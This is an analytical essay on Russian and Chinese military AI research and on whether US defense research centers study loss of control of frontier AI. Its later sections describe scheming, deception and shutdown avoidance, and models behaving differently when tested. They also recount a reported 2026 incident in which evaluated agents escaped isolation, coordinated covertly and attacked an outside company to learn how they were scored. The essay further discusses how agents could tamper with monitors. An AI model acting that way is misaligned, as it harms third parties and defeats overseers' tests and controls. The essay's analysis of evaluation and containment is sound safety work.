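Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, mapped Russia's civilian and military AI for the JAIC, the Pentagon's AI office at the time. Over a year they wrote more than 20 newsletters on new developments, then combined their findings in one report. They read Russian laws, official statements, product information, military journals and conference papers. For the military chapter they relied more on Russian news reports, which are a weak source for technical claims. They acknowledge that many people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it. They asked CNA's specialists in autonomy to help interpret the news reports but did not attempt a technical review.

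CNA describes the state as central to Russia's work on military AI. The Ministry of Defense has its own research institutes and a technology campus called ERA. The Advanced Research Foundation funds experimental machines, and Rostec, a state-owned conglomerate, builds many of the weapons. Several of these bodies often work on the same project. For example, the foundation and the company Android Technology developed a ground robot called Marker with help from a university and several institutes. Marker is mainly a test bed for machine vision, navigation and robots that work in groups.

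Edmonds and colleagues found serious weaknesses in Russia's AI development. Some Russians worried that dependence on federal money discouraged initiative and risk-taking. Trained people were leaving for better-paid jobs abroad, and it was unclear whether private companies would join the military's effort. Huawei and Samsung had substantial agreements in Russia, but most foreign partners had more to gain from working with the United States or Europe.

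### What Russian strategists wanted from AI

Russian strategists wanted AI above all for "information dominance on the battlefield", which means understanding events faster than the enemy and disrupting the enemy's command. This addressed an old weakness in reconnaissance. The Soviet military had enormous firepower but struggled to locate targets, and Russian reconnaissance was still poor in the 2008 war with Georgia.

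The National Defense Management Center in Moscow collects data from units across the country, and planners wanted AI to help sort this data while people made the decisions. Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu boasted that its supercomputer could store 236 petabytes, compared with the Pentagon's 12. But storage capacity is a poor measure of the quality of the center's advice. Russia's failure to take Kyiv quickly in 2022 suggests that its leaders either did not get an accurate picture from the center or ignored it.

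Russians disagreed about how much control people should keep over AI. President Vladimir Putin said in 2020 that AI systems should be "faithful assistants" under human control. Some analysts doubted that AI could replace a commander, because too little training data exists for it to find creative or risky solutions. But Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the head of a leading military academy, considered the move toward greater autonomy inevitable. Edmonds and colleagues could not tell where Russian planners would draw the line.

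The best-known Russian example of automation is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system that analysts believe is still in use. Leaders switch it on in a crisis, and it can command a retaliatory launch if its sensors detect a nuclear attack and the leaders can no longer give orders. A human crew supposedly has to check the sensor reports against the authority it received in advance. Edmonds and colleagues infer that Russia prefers partly automatic systems to fully automatic ones. That may be true of nuclear weapons, but Perimeter is weak evidence about drones, where a single mistake does far less harm.

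### What the count of AI systems included

People who cite the report often mention a count of more than 150 AI-enabled military systems. This number is easy to misread because Edmonds and colleagues "cast a wide net" and included any system that Russian sources linked to AI or autonomy, even if a source said only that it had "AI components". Their lists contain a howitzer that automatically exchanges data with command posts, a truck with driver assistance and a surveillance drone disguised as an owl. They also contain a family of combat drones that the aircraft maker MiG claimed to be developing but had never shown in public.

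An appendix gives each system's stage of development. Of the first 20 underwater vehicles in it, 3 were in "scaled production", 4 were "fielded prototypes" and 13 were at earlier stages. All three in production were for surveillance, and at least one was remotely operated.

A system listed as "fielded" was not necessarily ready for war. The report's appendix classes Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, as a fielded prototype, but another table lists it as in development. Edmonds and colleagues also doubted that Poseidon needed advanced AI, because planning a path across an ocean is fairly simple for a robot.

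A broad selection suits a survey of who is working on what. But the total mostly reflects how often Russian sources mentioned AI or autonomy, so it is a poor measure of how many weapons had working AI.

### The test in Ukraine

*Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* (Edmonds and Bendett, 2022), written shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, lists 18 uncrewed systems that Russia could use. Edmonds and Bendett expected drones to play a large role, especially in what the Russian military calls reconnaissance-fire complexes. In these, a drone such as the Orlan-10, which has a range of up to 120 kilometers, finds a target and reports its position. Artillery then fires, and the drone films where the shells land so that the gunners can correct their aim.

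They expected much less from robots on the ground and at sea. When Russia tested the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, in Syria, its communications and gun malfunctioned, and its operators struggled to understand what was happening around it.

Four months into the war, *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine* (Bendett and Edmonds, 2022) reviewed which systems had appeared. The table compares this review with the February list.

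| Kind of system | On the February list | Reported in use by July | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 11 | 10 | Surveillance and finding targets for artillery |
| Ground | 4 | 1 | Clearing mines, in a few staged-looking videos |
| Sea | 3 | 0 | None seen |

The ranking of air, ground and sea held up well. But the list only covered systems Russia "could" use, so Russia's not using one would not prove the list wrong. The list also left out the DJI Mavic, a small Chinese camera drone that anyone could buy and that both sides came to rely on. Edmonds and Bendett had noted that Syrian militants used such drones effectively and that Russia planned to buy quadcopters for all its services, but they did not foresee that Russian forces would depend on consumer models, many donated by volunteers.

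They also expected armed drones to play a larger role than they did. In February they described armed versions of the Orlan-10 and the larger Forpost as an important new way to attack ground targets. By July they had found only a few videos of the Forpost-R or another combat drone, the Orion, in use, and little public evidence of attacks by the Orlan-10. Russia had claimed to have about 20 Orions at the start of 2021 and may have been afraid of losing them. *Tomorrow's Technology in Today's War* (Konaev 2023) cites a British estimate that about 90% of drones used between February and July 2022 were lost.

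Before the war in Ukraine, Russia advertised drone swarms and claimed to have used one in a 2020 exercise, but Bendett and Edmonds found no swarms being used in the war.

It was harder to establish whether any Russian weapon used AI. Russia fired two types of loitering munition, the KUB and the Lancet, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. The KUB's manufacturer claimed to use AI in its drones, and Russian sources had advertised the Lancet as "highly autonomous". Bendett and Edmonds found little technical evidence for either claim, and several KUBs seem to have crashed without exploding. CNA's retrospective *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (September 2022) reported that open sources had not revealed any Russian military use of AI in Ukraine, but added that AI usually leaves no visible signs.

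Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains in her paper for CNA that an analyst usually cannot tell whether a weapon contains AI without access to its software. A video of a Lancet hitting a tank may look the same whether a person or a program chose the tank. In 2023 she still thought it was too early to conclude that either side was using AI at scale.

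More evidence came from the Ukrainian side. Ukraine had software from American companies that combined satellite data, translated intercepted Russian radio messages and helped identify dead soldiers. However, US and allied forces outside Ukraine had developed and were running most of the more advanced tools. The lack of evidence from Russia was therefore a reason to doubt its claims, but did not prove that Russia had no working AI.

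### Russian autonomy by 2026

CNA's September 2022 retrospective called the outlook for Russian AI and autonomy "bleak", a forecast that looked about half right by 2026. When it was published, sanctions had cut off Western hardware, MIT and Samsung had withdrawn, Huawei had reduced its research cooperation, and technology specialists were leaving the country.

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, agrees that Russia is not competing to build frontier models. Its developers adapt models that anyone can download, including Llama from the United States and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. But her study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, finds that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone, in combat.

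Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognize objects and make decisions, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. In combat, the drones kept flying where jamming had cut communications, seemed to choose their own targets, and used visual markings to coordinate in groups.

This is much better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure. If a drone has no link to an operator, nobody can approve or cancel its attack in flight. But it might still be flying to a place that a person chose before launch, so the missing parts alone do not prove that the software selects targets. That conclusion also depends on how the drones behaved in battle, and much of that evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Bondar's word "likely" seems right given these limits.

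Russia's use of the V2U also suggests an answer to the question about human control that Russian theorists left open in 2021. Jamming gives a military a strong reason to let a drone finish its attack without human control. According to Bondar, Russia has kept developing and using the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused. In 2023 Konaev judged that AI was having little effect on the risk of escalation in Ukraine, but she warned that this could change if both sides used untested systems more widely.

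CNA's forecast gave too much weight to sanctions. Bondar reports on 705 AI-related parts, such as processors, memory and sensors, from Russian uncrewed systems. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9% from China, although CNA had expected Chinese suppliers to fill much of the gap left by sanctions. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep from a determined buyer. Bendett and Edmonds had seen an early sign of this in July 2022, when Ukrainians found a Japanese engine and Canon camera parts in captured Orlan-10 drones.

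The location of a company's headquarters does not show who sold a part to Russia. The count also includes only parts that reached Russia, so it cannot show how many more drones Russia would have built without sanctions.

CNA's map also concentrated on ministries, state companies and official institutes. It included Molniya, a planned swarm of stealthy jet drones from the Kronshtadt design bureau. Russia later mass-produced a different drone called Molniya, which civilian engineers and volunteers had started as a garage project. The state paid for large-scale production after the drone proved effective in combat. Private drone schools then trained soldiers on new models faster than official courses could. CNA had noticed the volunteers by September 2022 and expected them to have a lasting effect, but it did not connect them with progress in AI.

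Some of the evidence for Russia's progress still consists of plans. The government wants 15,500 AI specialists to graduate each year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. If Russia meets that target and the graduates stay in Russia, the fivefold increase would ease the shortage that Edmonds and colleagues described.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls war with AI "intelligentized" warfare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied the idea for CNA in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021). Chinese strategists describe three stages of modernization, which can overlap. Mechanization gives a force engines, armor and aircraft. Informatization connects these through sensors and networks. With intelligentization, AI helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do, and uncrewed weapons do more by themselves.

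Suppose an air-defense brigade goes through all three stages. After the first, it has mobile missile launchers. After the second, each launcher can fire at an aircraft that a distant radar has found. In the third, software might predict the route of an attack, assign a launcher to each aircraft and send out decoy drones. The term "intelligentized" could describe a brigade whose officers approve each step or one whose officers only set the goal.

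In its 2019 defense white paper, China's government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Outsiders who study the PLA also depend heavily on its newspapers and journals, where an author may be announcing a policy, arguing for one or just trying to get published.

Articles that admit weaknesses are often more informative. Bresnick, also of CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defense experts saw technological obstacles to using AI in war. These experts have less reason to invent problems than successes, though a researcher may exaggerate a problem to get funding to solve it.

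CNA's 2023 study of AI and nuclear risk also covered China, but its scenarios were set in 2035 and did not describe what China can do now.

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so analysts cannot check its claims against its performance in combat, as they did with Russia's claims about swarms. If Chinese officials exaggerate as Russian officials did, outsiders may not find out until a war begins.

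### The sponsor and the idea of a race

CNA gave the JAIC a modest account of Russian progress, though a report of rapid progress would have helped the JAIC ask for money. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a short summary of the 2021 report, says that Russia "may not be a primary driver of AI innovation itself". The "bleak" outlook of 2022 gave even less support to anyone arguing for a race. The Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, funded Konaev's paper, and she was about as cautious as the researchers the Pentagon paid. The Pentagon's money therefore probably did not distort the findings on Russia much, though it may have influenced which questions CNA asked.

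How readers use such research poses more danger. Edmonds and colleagues describe an article in *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff, that discussed an American proposal for an automated nuclear retaliation system. The article did not mention that the JAIC's director had publicly rejected the idea. A Russian officer who read it could easily conclude that the United States was closer to building such a system than it was.

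An American official who cites 150 Russian AI systems without adding that many were prototypes or plans makes the same kind of mistake. These mistakes can reinforce each other. Edmonds and colleagues found that Russians expected full autonomy partly because of what they thought the United States and China intended.

CNA deserves credit for publicly reviewing its forecasts. But the 2022 retrospective does not cite sources for most of its judgments, and the pre-invasion forecasts did not include probabilities. If Edmonds and Bendett had given, say, a 70% chance that Russia would use armed drones every day, readers could now score that prediction and decide how much to trust similar ones about China.

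## Whether the centers study loss of control and frontier AI

People who study frontier models usually use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system exceeds its limits and people can no longer stop or correct it. People can also lose control of a machine because it has no link to an operator, as with the Russian V2U drone, which nobody can call back once it is in the air. The defense centers developed most of their methods for weapons. Some of these also help with frontier models, but others assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which frontier models do not always do.

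### Losing control of a weapon

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 used "loss of control" narrowly, to mean an enemy or other unauthorized person taking over a weapon. It required designers to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The Department of Defense's 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". This is somewhat broader, because an enemy can interfere with a drone by jamming it without taking control of it.

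The directive's definition of "failure" covers other ways of losing control, including human error, coding mistakes, lost communications, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations. The directive mainly aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to break off or get input from an operator. The military must also be able to disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behavior.

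The rule on deactivation comes closest to addressing the concerns about frontier models, because it applies regardless of what causes the behavior. But the directive covers only weapon systems and excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so a military program that broke into computers on its own would not need the directive's senior review.

The phrase "loss of control" survives in the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers. One of its tables matches the weaknesses of machine learning with the approvals a program needs. For approval under the directive, it lists these concerns:

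| Weakness | Concern under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Poor training or test data | Unintended engagements |
| Problems in human-machine teaming | Loss of control, unintended engagements |
| Brittleness (small changes in input have large effects) | Unintended engagements |
| Poor robustness (bad worst-case performance) | Unintended engagements, loss of control |
| Vulnerability to an enemy's actions | Loss of control |
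| Flaws in the development process | None listed |

A weapon can therefore get out of control because its operator is overloaded, it meets an unusually bad case, or someone attacks it. The last row of the table is the most relevant to frontier models. For approval of the model itself, that row lists "objective function alignment", and the guidebook explains that evaluators should check whether the reward used in training matches the mission's priorities. Researchers worry that a mismatch could lead a capable model to act against its users, but the guidebook does not connect the mismatch with loss of control.

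The directive's wording may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase could cover more than hijacked or broken weapons, since a system can be secure and work well but still exceed its authority. For the phrase to matter in practice, the Pentagon would have to turn it into something testers can check.

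### Losing control of an advanced AI system

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines the frontier sense as a hypothetical state. An AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unintended results. The institute, a policy research group, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats and lists seven behaviors to watch for:

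- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulating people, or working with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deception;
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation;
- drifting gradually away from the intended behavior.

It then defines warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the behaviors appear only in research or controlled evaluations, level 2 means isolated incidents occur in real use, and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work.

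According to the Institute for Security and Technology, all seven behaviors have already appeared in some form, but there is not yet hard evidence that AI could cause a loss of control. Both claims can be true because researchers have seen models deceive people and get around shutdown mechanisms, but have not seen a model that people were permanently unable to stop.

There is no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reviewed the existing ones and proposed three degrees. They depend on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop:

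- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

The degrees of loss of control make it easier to discuss a small incident without dismissing it or treating it as the start of a catastrophe. They work less well for weapons, because Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a proxy for severity. A military AI system that killed a family by mistake would probably rank as a deviation, the lowest degree.

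Stix and colleagues also explain that searching Pentagon documents for "loss of control" is misleading, because defense documents use the phrase for an enemy seizing a nuclear or autonomous weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 blurs the two senses further. Its definition includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which would cover a drone that strayed outside its patrol area. The bill would have the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, evaluate such risks.

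### What the centers have worked on

All four centers have done some work on language models or on more general AI. These examples come closest to the frontier problem:

| Center | Work | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Description of its services for language models (undated) | Offers interpretability and attempts to make systems misbehave, but gives no results |
| CNA | Companion report on AI in war (2018) | Rates the risk of AI destroying humanity as low because general AI seemed distant |
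| CNA | Study of nuclear operations for the State Department (2023) | Imagines launches without human approval, caused by faults and poor design |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Language-model project for the Air Force's AI Accelerator (current) | Aims for truthful models that resist attacks and do not leak information |
| SEI | Advice on cybersecurity evaluations, with OpenAI (2024) | Explains how to test what a model can do |
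| SEI | *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, with other researchers (2025) | Discusses misaligned systems and judges that they posed very little risk so far |

None of these publications examines how a frontier model might escape control. The SEI's researchers come closest by comparing a misaligned system to a disloyal employee. The nuclear study treats the possible consequences as very serious, but the machines it describes fail because people trained them on the wrong data or connected them badly. CNA's 2019 plan for the Navy recommended putting one official in charge of AI risks, which would help with both kinds of loss of control.

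The centers may know more than they have published, since a customer interested in frontier models for cyber operations would probably classify the findings. Still, the public examples are too limited to support a claim that the Pentagon's experts have examined the problem and found it manageable.

RAND, which runs three of the Pentagon's other centers, has addressed loss of control more directly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines what governments and companies should do when people can no longer restrain a general-purpose AI system. RAND also works for clients other than the Pentagon, and its summary of the report does not identify a sponsor, so the report is not evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a study.

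Somani and colleagues study loss-of-control emergencies and found that companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments also rely heavily on developers to detect the first signs, with few independent checks. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, especially if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. The SEI's procedure for security flaws gives a vendor time to write a patch before anyone publishes the flaw, but there might not be time for that with a runaway system.

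The report recommends regular drills, channels for whistleblowers, containment measures prepared in advance and possibly mandatory incident reporting. It also recommends that governments share information on who has large amounts of computing power. The drills would suit the defense centers well, since CNA already runs workshops on nuclear crises and the SEI has experience with security wargames.

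### When the system can recognize a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents coordinated the attack through unapproved message boards. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

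This incident doesn't clearly fit any of the institute's warning levels. The agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but the victim was a real company. By Apollo's degrees, it was probably a deviation, but it still seriously undermined the assumption that bad behavior can be observed safely in a test.

The guidebook for developmental testers names a related problem, *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training measures success. The Department of Defense's definition describes the result as a model that scores well in training but is ineffective in operations, which treats reward hacking as a problem of poor performance. In July, however, the agents' pursuit of a good score harmed a company that had no part in the evaluation.

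Frontier models also threaten the statistics of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology lists evidence that models can change their behavior when they detect an evaluation, and RAND's report warns that models may act differently in tests. To see the effect, suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test:

- If it never recognizes tests, 299 trials will almost certainly expose the problem.
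- If it recognizes 95% of tests, it misbehaves in only 0.25% of trials, and the testers have a 47% chance of seeing no failure at all (0.9975²⁹⁹).
- If it recognizes every test, more trials do not help.

In the second case, the testers could easily claim 99% reliability for a model that fails one time in twenty. These numbers are invented, and getting real ones for a military model would require comparing its behavior in tests and in use. But they show why keeping test data from contractors is not enough here, since the model could still recognize test questions.

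Graded autonomy, IDA's proposal to loosen supervision in stages, has a similar weakness. A frontier model might behave well while it has few permissions and worse once it has more, either because it can tell the difference or because it meets new situations. Its record under close supervision would then be poor evidence of how it would behave without supervision. Graded autonomy is still worth keeping as a form of containment because it limits the damage at each stage.

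Runtime monitors also work for frontier AI if they enforce simple limits from outside the model. For example, a monitor can block all connections to outside computers, regardless of why the agent attempts them. But the patrol boat's neural network could not affect the radar or the brakes. An agent that can write programs and find security flaws might tamper with its monitor, so designers have to treat the agent as a possible attacker.

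The number of agents also matters. If 700 agents each attempt one forbidden action and a monitor catches 99% of attempts, about seven will succeed. But the first alarm would almost certainly come early, so a monitor that stops every agent after one alarm would do much better than one that deals with each agent separately, unless the agents have all found the same gap in it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) illustrates how slow detection can be without such a rule. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

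Some of the directive's test rules assume that people can list what a system might do. After a weapon is changed, testers may have to examine each new "operating state", which for an automatic gun might be searching, tracking or firing. Testers cannot list every state of an agent that writes its own programs. Before fielding, they must also show that the military can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. If the weapon used a purchased frontier model, the vendor might have to make that correction.

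Hazard analysis probably adapts best, because an analyst can add new parts to the diagram. After July, those parts should include the evaluation. An analyst who drew the evaluators, the scoring program and the outside network as parts of one system could have asked what would happen if the agents reached the scoring program. That might have led someone to check how well the agents were isolated, though the method would not have predicted the attack.

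Stix and colleagues recommend considering where people use a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, which does not require understanding the model's inner workings. A planning assistant that can only read orders, for example, is much safer than one that can send them, even if both run on the same model. This approach closely matches the security advice of the SEI's researchers. Stix and colleagues also argue that malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if researchers learned to give models the right goals. If so, the centers' long experience with ordinary failures is relevant to frontier AI.

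But they expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access over time. That pressure already exists in the Pentagon, which measures how fast it deploys AI. A center can recommend strict permissions, but commanders and program managers decide whether to keep them.

### The proposal to make the centers official evaluators

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal process for assessing frontier models. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold. The government then asks for up to 30 days of access to those models before their developers release them to a group of trusted partners.

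A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' announcement objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides who meets it. The memo proposes that the Pentagon have FFRDCs do the assessments. It names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI, but not CNA. The process would work like this:

1. The agencies write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
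2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon issues a task order to a center.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full records.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined.
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The case for this is fairly strong because the centers have secure facilities, cleared staff and existing contracts. Their agreements also limit outside work, so an AI company cannot buy influence by becoming a large customer. The SEI wrote its 2024 advice with OpenAI, but that is a much weaker tie than payment. The SEI also set a precedent when it helped develop the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors.

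The assessors would be less independent of the government than the memo suggests. The IDA center it names does cryptologic research for the NSA, and a different IDA center wrote the testing roadmap. If the cryptologic center did the assessments, the NSA would have its own center check models against a standard that the NSA helped write. The under secretary who sponsors Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI also oversees the office that puts frontier models into military use.

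Relations between the Pentagon and the developers are a further problem. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* quotes a post by Hegseth that his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a center under his department would treat its models the same as other companies', which matters because the process depends on companies volunteering. The memo says the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but describes them as a significant improvement on the present arrangement. They would be an improvement in that they separate the test from the decision, but that separation would mean little if the NSA sponsored the center that does the testing, so it should not.

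The memo estimates that the program would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterward. It projects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first and 38 to 58 staff-years of work, less than 1% of the Pentagon's limit for all its centers. GAO published the number of staff-years each center received in fiscal 2021, although the memo says no public record shows this. The SEI had 203 that year, so the whole program would have taken 19% to 29% of them.

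Finishing evaluations quickly could be harder than the average figures imply. The memo sets aside 20 to 30 staff-years for the evaluations themselves. If each evaluation takes one staff-year, a center needs about 12 people working full time to finish it in 30 days. A team of 20 to 30 could evaluate about two models at once, which might not be enough if several companies released models in the same month.

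Others would give the job to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has agreements with AI companies and tests models before release. Tech Policy Press would have preferred a strong public standard to a classified process that strengthens the intelligence agencies. But according to the memo, CAISI has too little money and staff for the 30-day schedule and is not one of the national security agencies to which the order gives authority. Giving the job to Commerce would not guarantee transparency either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier company.

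The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a separate plan for mandatory testing by CAISI. It argues that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. This supports having a few public-interest evaluators, whether at CAISI or at the defense centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a compromise, a new FFRDC for AI under the Commerce Department. Congress's ban on new Pentagon centers would not apply to it, and its sponsor would not be a military customer of the companies it assessed. But the new center would take time to build, while the existing centers could start with a pilot year.

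None of these arrangements alone would make anyone an evaluator of loss of control. The executive order's benchmarks measure cyber capability, such as whether a model can break into a company's computers. That is important, but the July attack also raised the question of whether a model will do so without permission. An evaluator would need separate tests for that, including some that the model does not recognize as tests.

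The evaluators would also face the danger that OpenAI faced. The memo relies on isolated computers, but the announcement that contains it begins by describing agents that attacked an outside company even though they were supposed to be isolated. A defense center has more to lose than most because its networks hold military secrets. Since the benchmarks are classified, it cannot run them on ordinary computers away from its secure sites. It would need a separate facility with no connection to its other classified work, and it should have outside experts try to break out before it tests the first model there.
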